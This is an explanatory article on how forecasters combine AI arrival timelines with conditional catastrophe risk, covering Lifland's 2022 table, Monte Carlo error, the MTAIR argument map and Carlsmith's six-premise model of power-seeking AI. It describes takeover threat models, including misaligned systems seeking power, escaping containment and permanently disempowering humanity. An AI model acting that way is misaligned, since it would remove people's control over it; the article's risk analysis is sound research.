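# Simulation models that combine AI timelines with the risk of catastrophe

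## What does a simulation of AI catastrophe risk calculate?

Simulation models of AI risk estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and by when. A modeller starts with a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, adds an estimate of how dangerous that would be, and runs the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. Forecasters, AI safety researchers and decision analysts built most of the published models between 2021 and 2023. In these models, "catastrophe" usually means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as AI systems taking control and keeping it. Nearly every probability in the models is a subjective estimate because there is no data on such events.

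Those beliefs differ a lot. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article by the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, notes that one expert will commonly say 15% and another 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters. People build explicit models in the hope that those who disagree about the answer can at least find the input they disagree on.

A *timeline distribution* is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated AI capability first exists. The capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary. *Conditional catastrophe risk* is the probability of catastrophe given that the capability has arrived, which may depend on the year it arrives. *Dated risk* is the probability that a catastrophe has happened, or has become unavoidable,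 by a given year.

Conditional risk figures are easily confused with dated ones. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on AI takeover. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That risk is conditional on a policy as well as a capability. Christiano's dated risk for the next year was much lower, about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a figure that is both dated and conditional, near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. These figures are compatible, but they are contested.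 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus, even among people who fear such outcomes, that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### The basic formula

To get from a timeline distribution to a total risk, divide the future into periods. For each period, multiply the probability that the capability arrives in it by the probability of catastrophe given an arrival then. Add the products:

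**Total risk = Σ P(arrival in period *i*) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period *i*)**

Σ means "add up over all periods", and the vertical bar means "given". The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, including that the capability never arrives, in which case this kind of risk is zero. The formula is a standard identity of probability theory, so people dispute only the numbers and what counts as an arrival or a catastrophe.

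In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland posted his estimates in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), a discussion on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier surveys had asked about the chance of catastrophe or about timelines, but he knew of none that had asked how the first varies with the second. He put the overall risk at about 50% and divided the remaining 50% among three kinds of worlds in which things go well. He gave 10 percentage points to worlds where alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want of them) turns out fairly easy, 20 to worlds where researchers solve it through hard technical work without much help from governance, and 20 to worlds where coordination also slows AI development and gives them more time.

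He reasoned that extra years before AGI hardly matter if alignment is easy, and probably help if success depends on technical work. If success depends on coordination, he was unsure whether extra years would help or hurt. The leaders of a later race might not care about alignment, though more warning shots before then would help. His conditional risk therefore falls modestly with later arrival, from 65% to 45%. The table shows his figures, and its last two columns show the effect of moving 20 percentage points of probability from the latest period to 2025–2030.

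| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Weight in 2022 | Product | Weight after the move | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 28% | 16.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 28% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 18% | 8.10% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50.45%** | **100%** | **53.45%** |

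Lifland remarked that 50.45% was consistent with his original guess. That is unsurprising, because he had translated that guess into the five conditional risks. The sum shows that his beliefs are consistent with each other, but it isn't evidence for the 50%.

This forecast dates from 2022, and its first period has ended, on most definitions without AGI. (A reader of the thread asked which definition Lifland was using and got no answer.) Removing that period and rescaling the other weights to 100% makes the total 50.3%. Lifland's timelines have also shortened considerably. In 2022 he gave an 8% chance that AGI would arrive in 2025–2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They published that forecast alongside one for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027,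 which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Their biggest piece of evidence was a report by the evaluation group METR on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. Mother Jones points out that Anthropic redacted the report's most important data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. How far the weights should move is therefore still disputed, and the 2022 figures are now useful mainly as an example of the arithmetic.

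Moving a fifth of the total probability to dates more than thirty years earlier raises the overall risk by only 3 percentage points. The risk attached to that fifth rises from 45% to 60%, and a fifth of 15 points is 3. Because the overall risk is a weighted average of the conditional risks, it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Anyone who accepts Lifland's conditional risks will therefore get a total between 45% and 65% from any timeline, as long as AGI eventually arrives.

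Timelines affect the total risk more when the conditional risk falls more steeply from one period to the next. Lifland's thread soon became a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), which pools users' predictions. In November 2025, the pooled conditional risks were 50, 50, 28, 16 and 15% for roughly the same five periods. With Lifland's 2022 weights, the total risk is 22%, and the same 20-point move adds 7 points instead of 3.

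Such differences are between conditional forecasts, so they don't measure the harm caused by speeding AI up. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this known problem for forecasting questions in general. A world where AGI arrives in 2028 differs from one where it arrives in 2065 in many ways besides the date. For example, the technology may have proved easier, or governments may have behaved differently. Lifland's 60% and 45% reflect all of those differences, so a government can't use them to work out how much a thirty-year delay would reduce the risk.

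### From a total to a dated curve

After the move, the total rises by only 3 points, but the part contributed by arrivals before 2030 rises from 5.45 points to 17.45. If catastrophe immediately followed arrival, the risk of catastrophe before 2030 would more than triple.

Catastrophe need not follow at once, though, and a dated curve therefore needs one more input, the delay between arrival and catastrophe. For a target year *T* the formula becomes:

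**Dated risk by *T* = Σ P(arrival in year *t*) × P(catastrophe | arrival in *t*) × P(delay ≤ *T* − *t*)**

where the last factor is the probability that the delay, in cases where a catastrophe does come, is short enough to fit in before *T*. Suppose that the delay is always five years and that arrivals spread evenly within each of Lifland's periods. With no delay, his original figures give a dated risk of 20.85% for the start of 2040. With the delay, arrivals after the start of 2035 no longer count, which removes half of the 15.40 points from the 2030s and leaves 13.15%. The total over all time stays at 50.45%.

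To choose a delay, the modeller must decide which event the date refers to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several events that people conflate when discussing timelines, including the existence of a capability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. These events could be years apart. A model that dates the point of no return will show a higher risk for 2035 than one that dates extinction, even if the modellers agree about everything else.

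Forecasting questions differ in how they treat the delay between AGI and catastrophe. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) set a five-year window, so a slower catastrophe would not count. Metaculus has also pooled predictions of the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI, which gave 28.7 months. A modeller who thinks that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe might use this figure as the first part of the delay. If weak AGI arrived in the middle of 2029, superintelligence would then arrive near the end of 2031, and a catastrophe on that path would come too late to count towards the risk by 2030.

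### Monte Carlo simulation

Five periods and a fixed delay are simple enough to calculate by hand. Hand calculation is no longer enough when the delay and the conditional risks are uncertain and some of these quantities are correlated. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing inputs at random from distributions, calculating the result, and repeating this many times to show how widely the results vary. The method goes back to the first computers. According to a modelling textbook from TU Wien, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of using the random numbers they generated to work out the odds in solitaire and other simple games, and particle physicists soon adopted the method.

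A single run on Lifland's figures goes like this.

1. **Draw an arrival date.** The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and reads it off the cumulative curve, which gives the probability of arrival by each date. Vose Software's *What is Monte Carlo simulation?* calls this step the key to the method. Lifland's curve stands at 0.01 by 2025, 0.09 by 2030, 0.37 by 2040 and 0.62 by 2060. A draw of 0.53 falls between the last two, about two-thirds of the way along, so AGI arrives in late 2052.
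2. **Look up the conditional risk.** For 2040–2060 it is 50%.
3. **Decide whether a catastrophe follows.** The computer draws a second random number, say 0.31. It is below 0.50, so in this run there is a catastrophe.
4. **Draw a delay.** If the delay distribution yields four years, the catastrophe falls in late 2056.
5. **Record the outcome and start again.**

After 10,000 runs, the share that contains a catastrophe estimates the total risk. The share with a catastrophe before 2040 estimates the dated risk for 2040, and the same runs give the dated risk for any other year. Lifland's forecast has no end date for its last period, so anyone who wants to simulate dates after 2060 in step 1 has to assume one.

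The simulation will not give exactly 50.45%, because its draws are random. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* derives the size of this sampling error. If σ is the standard deviation of the individual results and *N* is the number of runs, the standard error of their average is σ/√*N*, and about 95% of simulations land within two standard errors of the true value. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near one half, σ is about 0.5. With a thousand runs, the standard error is therefore 1.6 percentage points, and about 95% of simulations give an answer between 47% and 54%. Ten thousand runs narrow that range to about 1 point either side of the true value. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

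Somebody who simulated Lifland's forecast before and after the 20-point move, with a thousand runs each, could easily see no rise, or a rise of 6 points. An easy remedy is to skip step 3 and average the conditional risks. These vary only between 45% and 65%, so a thousand runs give a standard error of less than 0.2 points. Yes-or-no runs work even less well for rare outcomes. If the true risk is one in a thousand, a thousand runs will contain one catastrophe on average, and more than a third of the time they will contain none.

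### What simulation adds to the sum

Simulating Lifland's figures alone only adds noise, because the sum can be calculated exactly. Simulation becomes useful when the inputs depend on one another.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds for the 2025–2030 row, one where AI progress is fast and the weight on that period is 28%, and one where it is slow and the weight is 8%, and that the conditional risk is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. If speed and risk are independent, the row contributes the average weight times the average risk, 18% × 60%, or 10.8 points. If the fast world has the higher risk, the row contributes the average of 28% × 80% and 8% × 40%, or 12.8 points. If the fast world has the lower risk, it contributes 8.8 points. The average inputs are the same in all three cases, so a table that lists only averages doesn't show which one applies. A simulation accounts for the difference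 by drawing a world first and then taking both inputs from it.

The modeller has to specify any dependence between the inputs. The MTAIR project's own model treats them as independent, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that the real covariances are probably not zero. No number of runs will reveal a dependence that the model leaves out, or show that an input set at 60% should have been 20%. A simulation calculates what its inputs imply, and more runs reduce the sampling error in the result, but they add no evidence about the inputs themselves.

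### Uncertainty about the event and about the number

Lifland's 60% for an arrival in 2025–2030 expresses uncertainty about whether catastrophe would follow. He might also doubt the figure itself, and think 40% or 80% about as defensible. A distribution over what a probability should be expresses *second-order uncertainty*, which the MTAIR team calls meta-uncertainty. Health economists, who simulate the costs and effects of treatments, make the same distinction. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, a study of drug submissions in Korea, contrasts first-order uncertainty, the random variation that no study can remove, with second-order uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers that go into it.

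A simulation with second-order uncertainty repeatedly draws a full set of probabilities and calculates the risk they imply, which produces a distribution of risks. Suppose each of Lifland's five conditional risks is equally likely to be 20 points too low or 20 points too high. The total risk then averages 50.45%, whether or not the errors are independent. If they have a common cause (for example, alignment is harder or easier than he thought), the total is either 70.45% or 30.45%. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically about 11 points from the average.

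Someone who has to act on a single probability can take the mean of such a spread, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends. The spread then indicates how far new information might move that person's view. It differs from sampling error, although the two can look much the same on a chart. Some curves in the MTAIR article are slightly wavy because the simulation behind them used a finite number of draws. More draws would smooth out the waves but would not reduce the disagreement among the experts.

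### Structural assumptions

A *structural assumption* is a choice about which events a model contains and how they connect, rather than about its numbers. Lifland's short table contains several. Its weights add up to 100%, which assumes that AGI will eventually arrive. The risk is tied to a single moment of arrival, although several companies might reach AGI over several years, each with its own chance of disaster. In the table, a frightening accident in 2027 cannot lead governments to delay AGI. The table also leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of AGI.

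Changing the percentages in a model does not test its structure. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical researchers, suggests comparing the results of models with different structures. This is sound advice, but it takes much more work because someone has to build a second model. Even in drug assessment, where analysts have data from real patients, the Korean study found that international guidance on structural uncertainty was largely vague.

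The published AI models differ in structure. The Carlsmith model, for example, estimates existential risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying six conditional probabilities. The first is a single probability that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible before a chosen year, usually 2070, rather than a curve of arrival dates. The output is therefore a single figure for the risk by that year.

Modellers in this field have mostly used Analytica, Guesstimate or Squiggle. Analytica is commercial software in which the user draws an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Guesstimate is an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges and distributions as well as single numbers. Squiggle is a small programming language for writing such estimates as code. The MTAIR team chose Analytica partly because people who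 cannot program can read its diagrams.

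## What did the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project build?

The MTAIR project built a large map of the arguments about AI risk and, later, a small working model. Its members published the map in 2021 and 2022. They planned to turn the map into a simulation by adding experts' probabilities, but they do not seem to have done so. The working model, from 2023, is separate software that multiplies six probabilities, and the project's published risk figures come from it.

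### Two earlier diagrams

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew AI risk as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents in nuclear power plants. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down through the failures that could produce it. The levels are joined by logic gates, which show whether all the failures below must happen to cause the one above (an AND gate) or just one of them (an OR gate).

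Their tree, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware, each version builds a better one, and the process ends with a superintelligence strong enough to take over the world. A catastrophe requires six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Superintelligence is reachable by this route.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
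- Its designers try to give it safe goals and fail, or never try.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody manages to deter it.

Some of these conditions have more detailed trees below them. Barrett and Baum also added decisions that might change the conditions, such as setting up review boards for risky research.

They assigned no probabilities to any of this, because they thought careful estimates would take far more research than one paper allowed. Each node could only be true or false. They were also unsure of some of the logic. For example, they listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same while the AI rewrites itself. They could not tell whether one measure would be enough or all four were necessary, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?".

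The choice of that gate can greatly change the result, even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose each of the four measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, protection fails only when all four fail, which happens about 6% of the time. If all four are necessary, protection fails about 94% of the time.

ASI-PATH has no dates, although Barrett and Baum thought timing mattered in two opposite ways. An early seed AI would have poorer hardware and programming tools, so it might improve gradually enough for people to contain it. But its designers would have had less time to make it safe.

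Three years later, Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram to help researchers find out where they disagreed. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, such as whether today's machine learning methods will scale up to AGI, whether AI progress will make a sudden jump on the way to AGI or after it, and whether a catastrophic failure would be almost impossible to see coming. Arrows lead from the answers to the scenarios and research approaches that they favour. For example, someone who expects failures to be invisible in advance has a reason to want near-mathematical proof that a system is safe, while someone who doesn't can put more trust in correcting mistakes along the way.

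Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows in their diagram stood for evidence or "soft relations", not logical implications. This causes trouble for a calculation, because software can't fill gaps as a reader can. In 2021 one reader started to rebuild the diagram in belief-network software, intending to add numbers, and noticed that no arrow ran from the hypothesis that machine learning scales to AGI to the scenario with many powerful AIs. The first seems an obvious reason to expect the second, but software would treat the two as unrelated. The diagram also had little on when AGI would arrive. Cottier and Shah had not tried to cover timelines fully, and knew of other people who were working on that.

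### The MTAIR map

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the MTAIR team. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for a year, and members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers. The team published its map as a series of forum posts in 2021 and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined as machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can quickly learn to. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change one's probability for B, whether or not A causes B. Some people argue that if HLMI were close, AI would already be disrupting the economy more than it is. In the map, this argument can lower the probability of very short timelines, although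 the lack of disruption is only evidence about how near HLMI is and does not delay it. The evidence is weaker for anyone who expects AI research to advance in sudden jumps, since HLMI could then arrive with little warning. Some other arrows do represent causes, so anyone using the map to choose a policy has to check what each arrow stands for, because changing A will not always change B.

The timeline calculation starts with hardware. For each year, the computing power available to an HLMI project is its budget divided by the price of computation. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It may keep rising along the steep trend of that time for some years, and then it grows with the world economy. If companies race each other, the budget rises to about the share of world GDP that technology firms spend on research. A large government project would raise it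 to around 1% of the richest country's GDP, which the team compared to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. The price of computation falls with Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, until an uncertain year, and then at a new rate that is also uncertain.

The available computing power feeds into a module on paths to HLMI. The team considered several routes, among them simulated evolution, the deep learning of the time with ordinary improvements, hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic methods, and designs that copy how human minds learn. A route generally succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds:

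**HLMI date = the earliest, over all routes, of the later of (hardware date, software date)**

The team used five reference points, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation a route needs. Four came, with small changes, from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. The human lifetime anchor is calculated by multiplying the brain's 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year, then by 18 years of growing up. A further factor allows for what evolution has already built into a newborn. The evolutionary anchor is based on the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, and includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. The team planned to use wide distributions instead of single values because these quantities are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

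Familiar opinions about AI correspond to particular settings in this module. Someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after it matches the brain's computing power puts a high weight on the human lifetime anchor. Someone who thinks deep learning will never reach HLMI might accept the "hard paths hypothesis" that few training environments lead straightforwardly to general intelligence. So two people whose timelines differ by decades can trace their disagreement to one or two settings.

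Taking the earliest of several estimated dates makes the result too early on average. Suppose two routes would both succeed in 2050, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten years too early or too late. The earlier of the two estimates then averages 2045. Taking the later of a hardware date and a software date has the opposite effect. The team pointed out both biases but did not know which was larger, and corrected for neither. It took a weighted average of the resulting date and cruder forecasts, which extrapolate past AI progress or compare AI with earlier technologies.

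The module passes on the date HLMI arrives and the kind of HLMI it is. Different kinds may need different safety work. A system that grew out of deep learning, for instance, may not need the same work as an emulated brain. The arrival date determines how much time researchers have to finish that work. The map therefore represents the link between arrival date and risk, which Lifland had to estimate in his head when he assigned lower conditional risks to later arrival dates.

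For takeoff, the period after HLMI arrives, the team mapped the arguments about whether AI will speed up its own improvement, whether progress will jump, and whether the result will be one powerful agent or many limited systems. These questions depend on each other. If HLMI behaves like an agent with its own goals, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. If it can do so, a very fast takeoff and a catastrophe both become more likely.

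A separate module deals with learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation. Training may produce a system that pursues its own objective, possibly different from the one its trainers chose. Cottier and Shah use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced also pursue pleasure, even when that leaves them with fewer descendants.

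The map includes two ways to prevent a misaligned HLMI. Researchers might align the system before it is running, or build it so that people can still correct it afterwards. The module on safety agendas covers research programmes with either aim. The map then leads to two kinds of failure. A single HLMI or a coalition might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and cause an existential catastrophe, or people might lose control gradually, perhaps without anyone seizing power.

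The map's arrows cannot form loops, so the team could not represent a cycle in which early AI raises economic growth, growth raises AI budgets, and larger budgets bring better AI. The team did include one shortcut, an option for AI short of HLMI to speed up research on algorithms. People who think AI's contribution to its own development will decide the timeline would find the map weakest on that point.

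### The plan for numbers

To get a probability of catastrophe from the map, the team planned to elicit numbers for its nodes from experts and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. The output would have included a timeline for HLMI and a probability for each kind of catastrophe. Users could have run the simulation on one expert's opinions, a weighted average of several experts' opinions, or their own opinions.

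The team did not want to start by asking experts for probabilities, because they might understand the questions differently. For example, researchers disagree about what a mesa-optimiser is, so if asked whether mesa-optimisers will emerge, they would be answering different questions. People who are not already worried about mesa-optimisers might be unable to answer usefully, which would bias the results towards those who are.

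Manheim and two colleagues therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups, adds any missing terms, and explains the choices to an interviewer. The team wanted to learn how each expert understood the subject before attaching numbers to it. As of 2021, they had tried this only on themselves and had not decided how to summarise the results.

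The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", which are doubts that don't belong to any particular node. These include whether long-range forecasting works at all, whether the experts' estimates are reliable, and whether the map has the right structure. A user who distrusted long-range forecasting could then have reduced the confidence placed in all of the simulation's results.

The job was large because a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, unless the modeller finds a simpler rule for combining them. Englander told a reader who hoped to see such numbers that the software already let people enter their own values and recalculate, but that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or to the formal elicitation. The 2022 summary report still describes an initial implementation that can take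 in probability estimates. In 2023 the team wrote that its only model at the time was the one based on Carlsmith's report. The team seems never to have published expert numbers for the full map or an overall risk calculated from it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The 2023 model takes its structure from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first appeared in 2021). Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, which are AIs with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand what they could gain by holding power. He was less concerned than some earlier writers with recursive self-improvement, extremely rapid jumps in ability, or a single actor coming to dominate the world, all of which are central to ASI-PATH.

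The table lists his six premises with their conditional probabilities, and its last column shows the product up to that point.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
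| Damage | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a risk of about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, so the 5% was already out of date when the MTAIR team used it.

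Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own six numbers. The MTAIR team put these into an Analytica model with roughly 150 objects. The model multiplies the six numbers, but most of it lets users compare reviewers, turn the inputs into distributions, and combine the answer with other kinds of argument. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the median result among the reviewers is 9.15%, nearly twice Carlsmith's figure, but their individual results differ enormously.

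Their answers on timelines were spread almost evenly from low to high, but they largely agreed that a complete takeover would be a catastrophe. More work on timelines might therefore be worthwhile, while more work on the takeover premise could hardly change the result.

The team also fitted a smooth distribution to the reviewers' answers. For each premise, it converted the probabilities *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measured their variance. It then took a normal distribution with the same variance and converted it back to probabilities. Repeatedly drawing one probability for each of the six premises and multiplying them gives a range of estimates of the overall risk. About 10% of these estimates are above 17%, and about 5% are above 27%.

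These percentages are shares of a probability distribution, not of the reviewers. In another chart in the same article, half of the distribution lies below 1%, although the reviewers' median is 9.15%. The method probably causes this difference, because the median of a product tends to fall as its factors become more uncertain. The model also treats the six answers as independent, so it can combine one reviewer's optimism about timelines with another's pessimism about alignment, even if no reviewer holds both views.

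Some reviewers left gaps in their estimates because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The fitted distribution does not account for this objection. Its width reflects only disagreement about the numbers among people willing to supply them, so it understates disagreement about AI risk as a whole.

### Weighing the argument against its track record

The team worried that a detailed argument can go wrong in ways that nobody notices, and so it added a second source of opinion, the *outside view*. To take an outside view of a claim, one ignores its details and looks at how similar claims have fared. The team described five such comparisons:

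- Humans gained power over other species through intelligence, and an AI more intelligent than humans might do the same to them.
- Many past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong.
- It would be a remarkable coincidence if this century were the most important in history, though rapid economic growth suggests that the present period is unusual.
- Futurists who could not check their forecasts against events have often done badly.
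- People tend to overestimate how much a new technology will transform society.

In discussing past predictions of catastrophe, the team drew on the idea of sleepwalk bias. Warnings usually describe what will happen if nobody acts. People easily mistake them for forecasts, and so underestimate how hard others will try to prevent a disaster once they see it coming. The team's example is the Cold War, in which bitter rivals avoided nuclear war.

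Users enter the risk they think such considerations alone imply, and choose how many times as much weight to give the Carlsmith calculation. Suppose a user takes Carlsmith's 5%, thinks the outside view implies 1%, and gives the calculation three times the weight. If the model takes an ordinary weighted average, the answer is 4%. With equal weights, which participants in a workshop on the model preferred, it is 3%. Another user might find the comparison with other species convincing and enter 40% instead of 1%. The same two weightings would then give about 14% and 22%.

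So the outside view can change the result more than Carlsmith's choice of numbers did, and in either direction. It has no obviously correct value, since the comparison with other species supports a higher estimate, the record of failed predictions supports a lower one, and the user has to decide how relevant each is to AI. The model is useful because it lets two people see whether they disagree about Carlsmith's premises or about how far to trust arguments of this kind.

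### A single number for timelines

As in Carlsmith's original, the date of arrival affects the 2023 model only through the first input, with 2070 as the default cutoff. Carlsmith's other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, so as long as they stay fixed, the whole model reduces to:

**Risk by 2070 = 7.9% × P(APS systems feasible by 2070)**

With Carlsmith's 65% probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, the risk is 5.1%. Someone with long timelines might enter 30% and get 2.4%, while someone with short timelines might enter 95% and get 7.5%. Even entering 100% raises the risk only to 7.9%.

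The model treats arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2065 the same, since both come before the cutoff. This mattered less in 2021, when Carlsmith's 65% left plenty of room for disagreement. A forecast like the 2026 one from Lifland and his colleagues puts the first input close to 100%, so shortening timelines by another five years barely changes the result. An earlier cutoff, such as 2035, would make the result sensitive to timelines again, but users would have to supply six new probabilities for it, because the cutoff is only a label that the calculation doesn't use. To plot risk over time, they would have to do this for every year on the curve.

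The other five numbers would probably change too, partly because they have the same deadline. If APS systems became feasible only in 2068, there would be two years before the 2070 deadline for companies to deploy them and for the systems to cause damage and take over. If they became feasible in 2030, there would be forty. People with short timelines should therefore give higher probabilities to some of the later premises, even if they think a late arrival would be just as dangerous in the end.

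Preparation time also matters, as it did in Lifland's forecast. But short timelines could reduce the risk in some ways. Barrett and Baum thought an early seed AI might take off more slowly, which would make it easier to contain. Cottier and Shah noted that the value of current safety research depends on whether current machine learning methods scale to AGI. If they do, AGI may come soon, but safety researchers will already have been practising on the right kind of system.

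With a timelines input of 95% and Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the risk is 7.5%. Two of those figures, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, are 40% each. If short timelines raise both to 50%, the risk is 11.7%. If short timelines lower both to 30%, the risk is 4.2%, which is less than Carlsmith's original answer even though APS systems have become much more likely. Shorter timelines can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on numbers that the model holds constant unless the user changes them.

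The 2021 map had an arrow for this, from the date of HLMI to the time available for safety research, but the 2023 model has nothing equivalent. The team did suggest shortening Carlsmith's argument to three steps: when AGI arrives, how difficult alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if an AGI is misaligned. With Carlsmith's numbers, these would be 52%, 40% and 24.7%, and the product would still be 5.1%. A modeller could replace the 52% with a full timeline distribution and let the other two steps vary with the year. They would need to define the terms carefully, because a forecast for AGI is not necessarily a forecast for APS systems.

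### After 2023

It is unclear when the project ended. One essayist believed in 2023 that it was defunct, but that year the team presented the Analytica model as MTAIR work and as a starting point. The team wrote that it aimed to evaluate several conflicting models as if they were competing experts, but it had not yet built the other models.

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to remove one of the obstacles, the work of turning written arguments into a model. Meyer's program, AMTAIR, uses large language models to convert a text into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The language model first sorts the text's claims into a hierarchy that shows which claims bear on which, using a notation called ArgDown. The program then adds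 probabilities in an extension of the notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. Once several authors' arguments are in this form, users can compare them, see what a policy would change in each, or connect some of the nodes to prediction markets to keep the probabilities current.

Meyer reports that the program extracted Carlsmith's argument, among others, and that it does in minutes what takes weeks by hand. He also calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary, so the evidence that the program is fast is stronger than the evidence that it is accurate. An extraction error, such as a missing premise, an arrow in the wrong direction, or a probability that the author never gave, could change the result a great deal.

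Carlsmith's report is also unusually easy to use for this purpose because he numbered his premises, arranged them in a single chain and stated a probability for each. A typical essay on AI risk might argue that competition between companies makes careful testing less likely, but give no figures. A node with three others pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and the language model would have to infer most of them from the essay's wording. Users would need to check these guesses with the essay's author before treating the network as that person's view.

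## What do published Squiggle and Guesstimate models contain?

Published Squiggle and Guesstimate models of AI risk are mostly one person's answers to a handful of questions, often with a deadline such as 2040. Some forecast when advanced AI will arrive, others estimate how much harm it would do, and very few do both. A search of the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the website of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit behind both tools, found only one model that multiplies a full timeline curve by a conditional risk, and it is a teaching example. There may be others that nobody announced. Squiggle Hub, QURI's site for sharing models, has more than 17,000 public Guesstimate models, according to Longterm Wiki's *QURI (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute)*.

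### How the two tools work

Guesstimate is a spreadsheet tool that Ozzie Gooen launched in 2016. A user types a range into a cell, such as 2 to 40 for the number of years until AGI, and refers to that cell in formulas elsewhere. Each cell shows the spread of its simulated results. To find the chance that AGI arrives by 2040, the user can add a cell that equals 1 when the simulated arrival date falls before 2040 and 0 otherwise, and read the probability from that cell's average.

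In Squiggle, the user writes the same kind of estimate as lines of code. The user can easily define the risk for any year once and then calculate it for as many years as needed, while a spreadsheet would need a cell for each year. According to Squiggle's *Introduction*, Guesstimate is generally easier for people who do not program, and Squiggle is meant for estimates based on intuition, not for data analysis.

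Squiggle and spreadsheets like Guesstimate only calculate forwards from inputs to outputs, so they can't update the inputs based on an observation. Suppose a forecaster believes that fast AI progress and difficult alignment tend to go together, and then sees several years of fast progress. Software for Bayesian inference could calculate how much more likely difficult alignment has become, but in Squiggle the forecaster has to revise the inputs by hand.

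### A short model in Squiggle

The inputs to the model below are made up. They are a 90% chance that AGI arrives between 2 and 40 years after the start of 2027, and a 20% risk of catastrophe when it arrives.

```
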